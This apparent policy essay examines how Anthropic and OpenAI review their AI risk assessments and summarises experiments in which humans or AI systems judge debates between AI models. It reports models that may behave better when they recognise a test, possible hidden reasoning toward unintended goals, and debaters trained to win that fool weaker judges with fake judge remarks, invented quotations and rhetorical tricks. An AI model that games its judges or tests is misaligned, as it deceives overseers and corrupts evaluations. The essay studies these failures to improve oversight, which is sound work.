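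Neither the Israeli department nor the proposals at the CIA seem to have required leaders to answer the critic. Such a requirement might have made the most difference in September 2023, when leaders could receive four warnings and carry on without explaining why. Wagner argues that analysts who dismiss a warning should state in their assessment which explanations they have ruled out, what would follow if they were wrong, and when they will re-examine their assumptions about the enemy.

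A review board could require the same. If the lawyer argues that attackers will get past the model's filters within a month, the head of security should reply in writing before the release. She might answer that outside testers have tried for six weeks and failed, and that she would withdraw the model if one succeeded. The lawyer would then know which result to look for, and the board would have committed to acting on it.

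## How AI companies review their own risk assessments

Anthropic and OpenAI both have people criticise a risk assessment before the chief executive accepts it, but neither company's rules assign anyone to argue against a release regardless of their own view. The critics say what they think, so they are closer to red teams than to devil's advocates. In the reviews of Anthropic's assessments published between October 2025 and May 2026, critics found real weaknesses in the arguments but accepted the overall conclusion every time. Nobody has measured whether the criticism made the company's estimates of risk more accurate.

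### Anthropic's procedure

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company assesses the dangers its models pose and the safeguards against them. Staff specialists draft the report. The company then asks for internal comments on "potential methodological weaknesses, analytical gaps" and places that need more evidence, and it usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report with these comments and make the final decision.

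They then send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the board. A critic's objections therefore reach the people above the chief executive even if he is not persuaded, but only after he has decided. The board and the Trust need to approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal risk argument, which is that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

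The procedure doesn't require anyone to answer the comments. If the review board worked this way, the lawyer's memo about the untested ability would go to the most senior decision-makers with the rest of the file, but nobody would have to reply to it.

Unless the Trust requests an outside review, Anthropic must commission one only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusion. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies.

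Soon after Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, Williams and Freund objected to these narrow conditions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, writing that the company would "effectively be grading its own homework". Their objection is now somewhat weaker. According to Anthropic's (2026) update log, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report since 29 April, and it must approve the reviewers.

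Outside reviews can still come late. A reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and has 30 days to comment, so the comments can arrive 37 days after the board received a report that the chief executive had already approved. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. But not every new model comes with a risk report, so even a prompt reviewer will often judge models that customers already use.

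### OpenAI's advisory group and the Preparedness team

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the main critic is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group receives one report on what a model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, another on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards.

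The group can only advise and has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject its recommendations or decide without it. The company's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A member who wants another term has some reason not to object too often, although there is no public evidence that anyone has withheld an objection.

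| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Staff specialists | Staff, in separate reports on abilities and safeguards |
| Who criticises | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group, which may consult outside experts |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Who can step in | Trust can request outside review; board and Trust must approve some reports | Board can reverse the decision |

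OpenAI's framework explicitly gives directors the power to reverse decisions, which Anthropic's policy does not mention for ordinary risk reports. Directors can use this power only if they know there was a disagreement. The OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports and review decisions, whereas Anthropic's board receives the internal criticism automatically. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets its legal duties, also commits the company to writing down why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning, so a critic has something definite to check.

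The Preparedness team was a separate team that assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff now lead on separate subjects, but disagree about whether that means the team has been disbanded.

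The new arrangement may have advantages, since people who work beside the engineers can hear of a problem early. The Next Web also points out that colleagues may send warnings to a central safety team and then do nothing about them. But a danger that falls between two subjects could end up with nobody responsible for it, and staff inside a product team may have to criticise their own team's work. The experiments with teams of AI agents don't settle the matter, since naming one safety lead helped a lot on one task and barely on the other.

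After the change, OpenAI did reach at least one conclusion that slowed its own development work. On 7 August it determined that its coming model Astra might have "Critical" cybersecurity abilities, the highest level in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The company has not said who made the August decision. It acted shortly after its own models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that incident may have influenced the decision more than any reviewer did.

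A devil's advocate could usefully have asked that month whether OpenAI was following its own framework, which calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI had slowed the model's training and paused parts of it. Whether the rule applied is debatable, since the finding was still preliminary. The public documents don't show whether anyone inside the company debated it.

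### The pilot review of October 2025

The most thorough published review was a rehearsal. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the model Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions of its own that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and the outside testing organisation METR criticised the drafts through several rounds of revision.

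Both groups could read all the text that the company removed from the public version, as well as evidence that was not in the report. Bowman, the lead drafter, adds in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that METR could request information directly from many parts of the company and had no financial relationship with it. Arranging this access took a few attempts because nobody knew at first what an outsider should ask for.

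Both reviews agreed with the assessed level of risk but criticised parts of the argument. METR found that Anthropic had been imprecise about which kinds of reasoning the model could not hide, and that some conclusions might therefore be overconfident. METR's main disagreement was that the model could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" reasoning towards unintended goals without the report's tests making this obvious. METR thought this unlikely, so it lowered its confidence in the result only slightly.

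The drafters report that they substantially revised their account of how harm could happen, and that the work supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. They credit both the drafting and the reviews, so we can't tell how much the critics contributed. Some of the benefit clearly came from having to write everything down, which a company could do without a critic. For example, Bowman describes a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, which turned out to matter for two or three of the nine routes to disaster in the report.

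The exercise took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. Claude Opus 4 came out in May and the report in late October, so the critics could not have influenced the release. The drafters thought more time would have resolved some of their disagreements with the reviewers, but they chose to publish. According to Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the document was "not currently load-bearing" under the company's policy, which means no decision depended on it. It is probably easier to be frank and to take criticism well when the review cannot delay a launch.

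### METR's reviews in 2026

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was over how likely the alignment tests were to detect bad behaviour if the model was prone to it. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, so it suspected there might be more.

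This objection can matter a great deal even if the test results are perfectly correct. Suppose the chance of a serious problem is p before the test, and the test detects such problems with probability s and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that there is a problem anyway is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If the chance of a problem is 10% before testing and the test catches 90% of problems, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If the test catches only half of problems, the chance falls to about 5%, and if it catches 20%, to about 8%. A board that is told only that the test was passed can't tell which of these cases it is in.

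METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to use that evidence in March, but it did not exist when the developer decided to release the model.

METR's review in May was harsher. It covered the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and METR concluded that this claim was not adequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

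METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a whole field of research. The miscounted answer was less serious, but a colleague with the survey data could have found the mistake in minutes. Either no internal critic checked the count or the correction was not published.

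Anthropic prepared revisions to both 2026 reports, and METR reviewed the revised versions too. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* keeps its main objection, that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR published its reviews of the original and revised versions side by side and told readers to start with the originals. This is useful because a reader who saw only the revised report would not learn what the company was first willing to publish.

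### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, was the first since the Trust gained the power to request an outside review, but the Trust did not request one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* both noted this. Mowshowitz thought the trustees should at least request one next time.

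The report included a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. According to Mowshowitz, the review raised a substantive worry that he shares: a company that knows what it will measure will tend to manage the measurement. But the report assesses Claude models, and Anthropic both wrote the report and trained the reviewer. If the training left a blind spot, the reviewer and the model under review could well share it.

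Mowshowitz, who found the report a moderately positive surprise overall, complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. In at least one place, though, Anthropic did adjust for its uncertainty, rating the risk of harm from misaligned models "low" instead of "very low".

He also brings up a failure that readers of a draft would probably have missed. Anthropic had run tests in which its models had unintended access to the internet, and it noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large search through old records. A critic can question the reasoning in a finished document, but she needs access to the records, and time to search them, to find what the drafters don't know.

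### What an endorsement is worth

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in all three of its reviews. The conclusions may have been right, or METR might accept almost any conclusion of this kind. Three reviews are too few to tell which, since even a reviewer who rejected half of all conclusions would accept three in a row one time in eight.

How much an endorsement should reassure a board depends on how often the reviewer endorses conclusions that are wrong. Suppose the review board thinks there is a 10% chance that a report seriously understates the risk. One reviewer accepts 95% of sound conclusions and 80% of unsound ones, and a stricter reviewer accepts 90% and 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the difference matters:

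| Reviewer | Chance the report is wrong, after an endorsement |
|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.855) ≈ 8.6% |
| Strict | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81) ≈ 2.4% |

A lenient reviewer's approval is very weak evidence that a risk report is sound, but it would look the same as a strict reviewer's approval in meeting minutes. No one knows whether the actual reviewers are closer to lenient or strict, because there is no record of their verdicts on reports that later proved wrong.

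The verdicts are also in words rather than numbers, so two people who agree that a risk is "very low" might mean one in a hundred and one in a hundred thousand. None of the published reviews compares the drafters' stated probabilities before and after the criticism, so Brier scores can't be calculated from them. The reviews show that critics improved some arguments, but it is unknown whether they improved anyone's calibration.

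### Comparing four designs

A company could give the critic's job to a rotating devil's advocate, a standing internal team, an employee who sincerely disagrees, or an outside reviewer. The published cases include only the standing team and the outside reviewer. The ratings below are inferences from those cases and the experiments on dissent.

| Design | Independence | Access to information | Credibility with the board | Danger of false reassurance |
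|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating advocate in the meeting | Low | Low without extra time | Low | High |
| Standing internal team | Moderate | High | Fairly high | Moderate |
| Sincere internal dissenter | High in opinion, low in job security | Depends on the job | Depends on track record | Low if she speaks, high if silence counts as consent |
| Outside reviewer | Highest | Whatever the company shares | High | High if only the verdict circulates |

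The rotating advocate is the easiest to arrange and probably the weakest. Anthropic's drafters worked for months, mostly to find out who would notice a given problem and how quickly those people would respond, and METR needed private documents and follow-up questions to judge the answers. With an afternoon to prepare, the review board's lawyer could catch a miscounted survey answer if someone gave her the data, but she probably couldn't work out how sensitive the tests were. Her colleagues would know that she had to object to something, yet the minutes would record that the board had heard the case against release. For a major decision, that record could do more harm than her arguments did good. She may still be well worth having for the many small decisions that nobody else will review.

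A standing team can learn where the weak points usually are and check whether last year's promises were kept. Anthropic's stress-testers had the same information as the drafters and published their critique under their own names, which makes the critique harder for a manager to soften. But they work for the company, and Anthropic's rule against outside reviewers with a financial interest in it would presumably exclude most of its own staff. After several rounds of joint revision, critics may also come to feel that the text is partly theirs. The team could guard against this as METR does, by keeping its comments on the first draft and showing them to the board alongside the final version.

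The employee who sincerely disagrees has an advantage that the company can't assign to anyone, since her objection is itself evidence. Anthropic now gives the full report to at least 200 employees. If each had an independent 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw and speaking up, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

But if each reader's chance falls to 0.1% because they assume somebody else has checked, the figure drops to about 18%. So it may mean very little that 200 people read it and nobody objected.

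Both companies let employees report suspected violations of the rules. Anthropic also accepts anonymous reports, promises protection from retaliation and gives employees more than one place to report. These channels don't quite suit an engineer who thinks everyone followed the rules but still underestimated the danger. She can comment when Anthropic collects feedback, if she is among the people it asks. A board that wanted to hear from her would do better to ask a sample of the assessment's readers privately for their own risk estimates before it meets.

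Outside reviewers risk the least by being blunt, and METR's verdict in May suggests that at least one of them is willing to be. But they still depend on the company for access, so a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has some reason to be polite. OpenAI is now trying a closer arrangement. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with a secure environment on site. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Working inside the company should help the assessors find things that don't appear in any report. It may also make them more like colleagues, which is presumably why the company needs rules on conflicts of interest.

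People may remember only the verdict of an outside review. "METR agrees that the risk is very low" accurately summarizes the May review but omits METR's view that the company had not shown this. A board could avoid this problem by asking every reviewer to answer separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the company made its case with the evidence available on the day of the decision. In May, the answer was yes to the first question and no to the second.

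## Experiments in which humans judge debates between AI systems

In recent experiments, people who read a debate between two AI systems ended up with more right answers than they started with, while people who heard from only one system did not. The gain was modest, and it came mostly because people who heard both sides were much less likely to abandon a right answer. These results may not carry over to AI risk, because the questions had known answers and because a system that learns to win debates can also learn to exploit its judge's mistakes.

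### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Suppose the review board wants to know whether attackers could get past a model's filters, but can't follow the technical evidence itself. A debate would go like this:

1. The board puts the question to two equally capable AI systems.
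2. The systems take opposing answers, one that the filters would hold and one that they would fail.
3. They argue in turn, and each can attack what the other has said.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

Each system tries only to win, and a win for one is a loss for the other. The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the system with the true answer has an advantage, and training systems to win debates would also teach them to argue honestly.

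In most experiments the researchers assign the answers, so one system has to defend a false one, like the board's lawyer when she argues against a release she privately supports. As with any assigned advocate, only the systems' arguments count as evidence. But in AI debate each answer has an advocate and a separate person judges, whereas a devil's advocate usually argues alone against a group that already has an opinion and will make the decision.

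Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question the system. They typically assign this consultant the wrong answer half the time. A board that hears a safety assessment only from the team that wrote it is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy, although the team may be right more than half the time.

Obfuscated arguments, as researchers call them, are one way debate could fail. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, a dishonest debater may be able to build an argument in which its opponent can only guess where the false step is. The opponent then can't show the judge the mistake, even if it knows there is one.

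### The first experiments

In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns, written by people, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on reading-comprehension questions about long texts. But in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which used questions from the same collection, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared (78% after a debate and 80% after a consultancy).

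Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the 2023 team attributed its better result to letting the judge ask questions and decide when to end the debate, and to keeping the judge from reading any of the story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story from the judge but used AI debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, and human judges did better than AI judges.

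Hiding the story makes these results harder to interpret, because debaters could help simply by quoting passages the judge had not seen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can also read the text. In a 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, AI judges saw the same information as the debaters on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

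The 2024 study also included a condition in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. The matching form of consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer, is a fairer comparison than consultancy with assigned answers, because a consultant may argue badly for an answer it would reject. This debate condition also resembles a review board more closely, since the safety team argues for the conclusion it has reached and the lawyer is assigned to oppose it.

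### The experiment with 507 judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 human judges and no hidden text. The questions came from ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. For instance, judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (the correct answer) or only paid for research into them and then lost interest. Judges first chose an answer and rated their confidence. They then read a three-round debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued each side in turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

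The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 judges who read a debate and decided alone (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among 80 judges who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two changes differ by about 19 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from 2 to 36. Debate therefore probably helped more, but how much more is very uncertain.

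The published percentages also show how many judges changed their minds. Of the 38 judges who had the right answer before the debate, 4 abandoned it, and of the 54 who had the wrong answer, 19 corrected it. Judges did much worse in consultancy, where 18 of the 41 who started with the right answer abandoned it and 16 of the 39 who started with the wrong one corrected it.

An accuracy of 57.6% is modest, and with 92 judges it is statistically compatible with guessing. The judges started below 50% partly because about half held a false belief about the wider subject, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the researchers had written the false answers to fit that belief. Judges with a wrong answer switched more than three times as often as judges with a right one, which suggests that the debate did more than confuse people into switching at random. Random switching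 would also have raised accuracy towards 50%, but judges would then have switched from right and wrong answers equally often.

Another 232 judges read the same kind of debate and answered again before a group discussion. Including them makes the estimated gain smaller but more reliable, at 10 points instead of 16. Accuracy among all 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. They abandoned 25 of 157 right answers (16%) and corrected 58 of 167 wrong ones (35%).

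Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate. In another version of the experiment, 89 judges read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether people apply what they learn from a debate to related questions.

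### Judges with strong opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm views. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. They judged, for example, whether homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies.

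Debate's advantage was clearest among judges with mainstream views, whose final scores were 71.1% after debates and about 56% after consultancies. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between their final scores (69.0% and 64.3%) was not statistically significant. When a single consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges who had started with the right one kept it only 39.5% of the time.

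The results can be split in the same way as those of the 2026 experiment:

| Judges | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate (92 judges) | 11% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate (mainstream views) | 13% | 43% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy (mainstream views) | 36% | 42% |

Judges corrected wrong answers about as often after consultancy as after debate, or slightly more often, but they gave up right answers much more often after consultancy. Presumably the second debater answered persuasive false arguments with replies the judges could not have thought of themselves. The lawyer might therefore be most useful when the board already suspects a problem and the safety team is about to argue, in a polished presentation, that everything is fine.

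These two rates determine whether a debate improves accuracy. Let a be the share of judgments that are right beforehand, d the share of right answers that people abandon, and c the share of wrong answers they correct. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)c − ad

which is positive only if a is below c / (c + d). With the rates for the 324 judges in the 2026 experiment, that threshold is about 69%. At the same rates, a board that was right 80% of the time before a debate would be right only about 74% of the time after it. The rates would probably differ for such a board, since people who are right for good reasons should be harder to talk out of their answers. But experiments with poorly informed judges can't establish that, and an advocate may well do more for a confused board than for a competent one.

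Rahman and colleagues also treated judges' final confidence as a probability and calculated Brier scores, which were 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so judges who had read a debate did slightly better than that, and those who had questioned a consultant did much worse. Both groups were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

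### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the experiment, they sorted 216 of the people who had read debates into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. When votes were weighted in proportion to confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. After the debate, weighted voting gave the correct answer in only two more groups out of 72 than equal voting did, so there is little evidence that weighting matters.

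Much of the benefit of voting is simple arithmetic. If three people are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p)

If each judge is right 58.6% of the time, the majority would be right 62.8% of the time, very close to what the equal-vote groups achieved. But if each judge is right only 41.3% of the time, the majority would be right just 37% of the time, because voting raises accuracy when judges are individually better than chance and lowers it when they are worse.

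Discussion after the debate barely changed how many people were right. In one condition, 127 people discussed their answers in small groups with a neutral coordinator, and the number who were right went from 80 to 79. In another, 105 people each talked with two AI systems that argued opposite sides, and the number went from 57 to 60.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some of these models started with high accuracy, so they had more right answers to lose. When the researchers instructed models to hold a false belief about the subject, Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after debates (13.1% to 8.1%), which looks like entrenchment, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.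 All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so newer judges may behave differently.

When AI judges discussed their answers, they tended to give in to the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The correct judges switched more often even though they were more confident on average. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Requiring panels of three to agree on a single answer did more harm, cutting accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where most judges started from a correct belief.

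In panels that mixed models from different companies, wrong minorities changed their answers more often than correct ones. The difference from single-model panels was clear with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21). Carro and colleagues also gave each judge in the mixed panels a different personality and background, so the benefit might not come from mixing models. The human groups did not show the same tendency for correct minorities to give in. Still, when a company asks seven copies of one model to review a risk report, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent reviewers.

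### Belief and the first objection

Human debaters drift towards the side they are assigned to argue. With AI debaters, researchers have instead studied whether a system argues better for a view it already favours. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four models answer 145 questions without settled answers, mostly moral dilemmas, and then debate them with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. All four won more easily when they defended their earlier answers. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which view each model held, it rated arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

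The researchers suggest that arguing against one's own view may take more elaborate work, but the wins may have a simpler explanation. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a dilemma in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating. If the models share many moral views, the judge often already preferred the side a debater believed, and the debater's conviction may not have contributed to the wins. The experiment had no human judges and no right answers, so it can't show whether a board would be better off with an AI advocate that agrees with its assigned case.

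The researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the debater. When the models could choose a side, they often switched to the judge's view. An AI advocate that knows the chair's opinion and can choose its own position might therefore support the chair. Assigning the position prevents this, an advantage of the devil's advocate role that most researchers studying sincere dissent overlook.

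A debate experiment by Elasky and colleagues bears on how much argument a board needs to hear. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening message. In those pairings, removing the later rebuttals left the judge's verdict the same in 94% to 99% of cases.

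The other two pairings gained nothing. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself in at least 67% without a critic, but in no more than 31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Human board members could easily do the same with the lawyer's objections.

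### When debaters learn to exploit the judge

Unlike Elasky and colleagues, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained their debaters to win. One model solved mathematics problems, a copy of it argued that the solutions were wrong, and a weaker model judged whether each final answer was right. Training rewarded the solver and the critic for convincing the judge. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver with no critic. It soon learned to deceive the judge by inserting remarks written as if they came from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions contained them. Its accuracy rose at first and then declined.

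With a critic, the solver's accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one, and it stayed high for much longer. The researchers considered this result encouraging for debate, but it depended on a limit of up to 150 words on the critic's messages. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit their judges unless something restrains them.

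Telling the critic to be fair did not work. In one version, it was told to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws. But it was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, so by late in training it rarely conceded and often quibbled over the wording of the problem. A chair who praises the devil's advocate whenever she wins could undo an instruction to be fair in the same way.

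When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the solver had misread the question. Allowing the solver a rebuttal did help in that case, and the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that rebuttals add little, because a rebuttal probably helps much more when the critic has a reason to bluff and the judge can't easily detect the bluff.

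Models can learn to exploit a judge even without a debate. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to get an AI judge to accept their answers to school mathematics problems. With one judge, the share of a model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool.

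Rhetorical tricks can sway human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a trick: extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to fix the reader's first impression. The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

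Only 30% of the participants who read a manipulated debate could tell which side had used the trick. Of those who could, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of the others. Judges also seemed to favour whoever spoke first. They were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed for each of the four stories, so part of this difference may be because two of the stories were harder. In the 2025 experiment with moral dilemmas, the AI judge favoured the second speaker. A board could avoid the problem by having both sides submit their arguments at the same time.

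People who explained their verdicts by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave explanations. They may simply have been better at judging the case. But a board could easily ask each member which test result or record their verdict is based on.

### From known answers to AI risk

Researchers could measure accuracy in these experiments because they knew the answers. Some of a review board's questions can also be checked, such as whether the tests covered a particular ability or whether a survey supports the safety team's conclusion, so the board could eventually find out whether its debates favour the truth. But if nobody can establish which side was right about the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, nobody can tell whether the board followed the better argument or the better speaker. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive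 but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect on such questions than in mathematics.

A debate between two answers can also make them look equally likely. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, exactly one of two plausible statements was true, so 50% was a reasonable starting point. Serious harms are usually much less likely than that. Suppose the board thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and that a judge of a debate picks the right side 58.6% of the time whether the model is safe or not. By Bayes' rule, a verdict of "unsafe" should raise the board's estimate only to about 14%, and a verdict of "safe" should lower it to about 7%. Even a panel that is right 65.3% of the time should move the estimate only to about 17% or 6%, so a board that simply adopted the winner's conclusion would greatly overreact.

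These problems are another reason to debate narrow claims instead of the whole decision. The board could have its two debaters, human or AI, argue about whether attackers will get past the filters within a month, and ask each member to write down a probability before reading either side. Carro and colleagues needed people's answers from before the debate to show that it had helped. Without those answers, it would have looked as if people had learned almost nothing, since only 57.6% were right at the end.

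As the claims are settled, the board should count how many right judgments members abandoned and how many wrong ones they corrected. The difference shows whether debates are helping overall, and each count suggests a different remedy. If members keep abandoning right judgments, the critic may be winning with tricks, and a word limit or a written reply might help. If they rarely correct wrong ones, the critic probably needs better access to the evidence.

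Members should also vote before they discuss the debate. In the human experiment, the benefit of having several judges came from voting, and conversation added nothing measurable. A panel with different backgrounds should gain more from the vote than one whose members share blind spots. If some judges are AI systems, the board should take them from different developers. The members can still talk afterwards, but the chair should keep the first votes. If only the engineer voted that the filters would fail, and she then changed her mind during the discussion, the board will want to know why.
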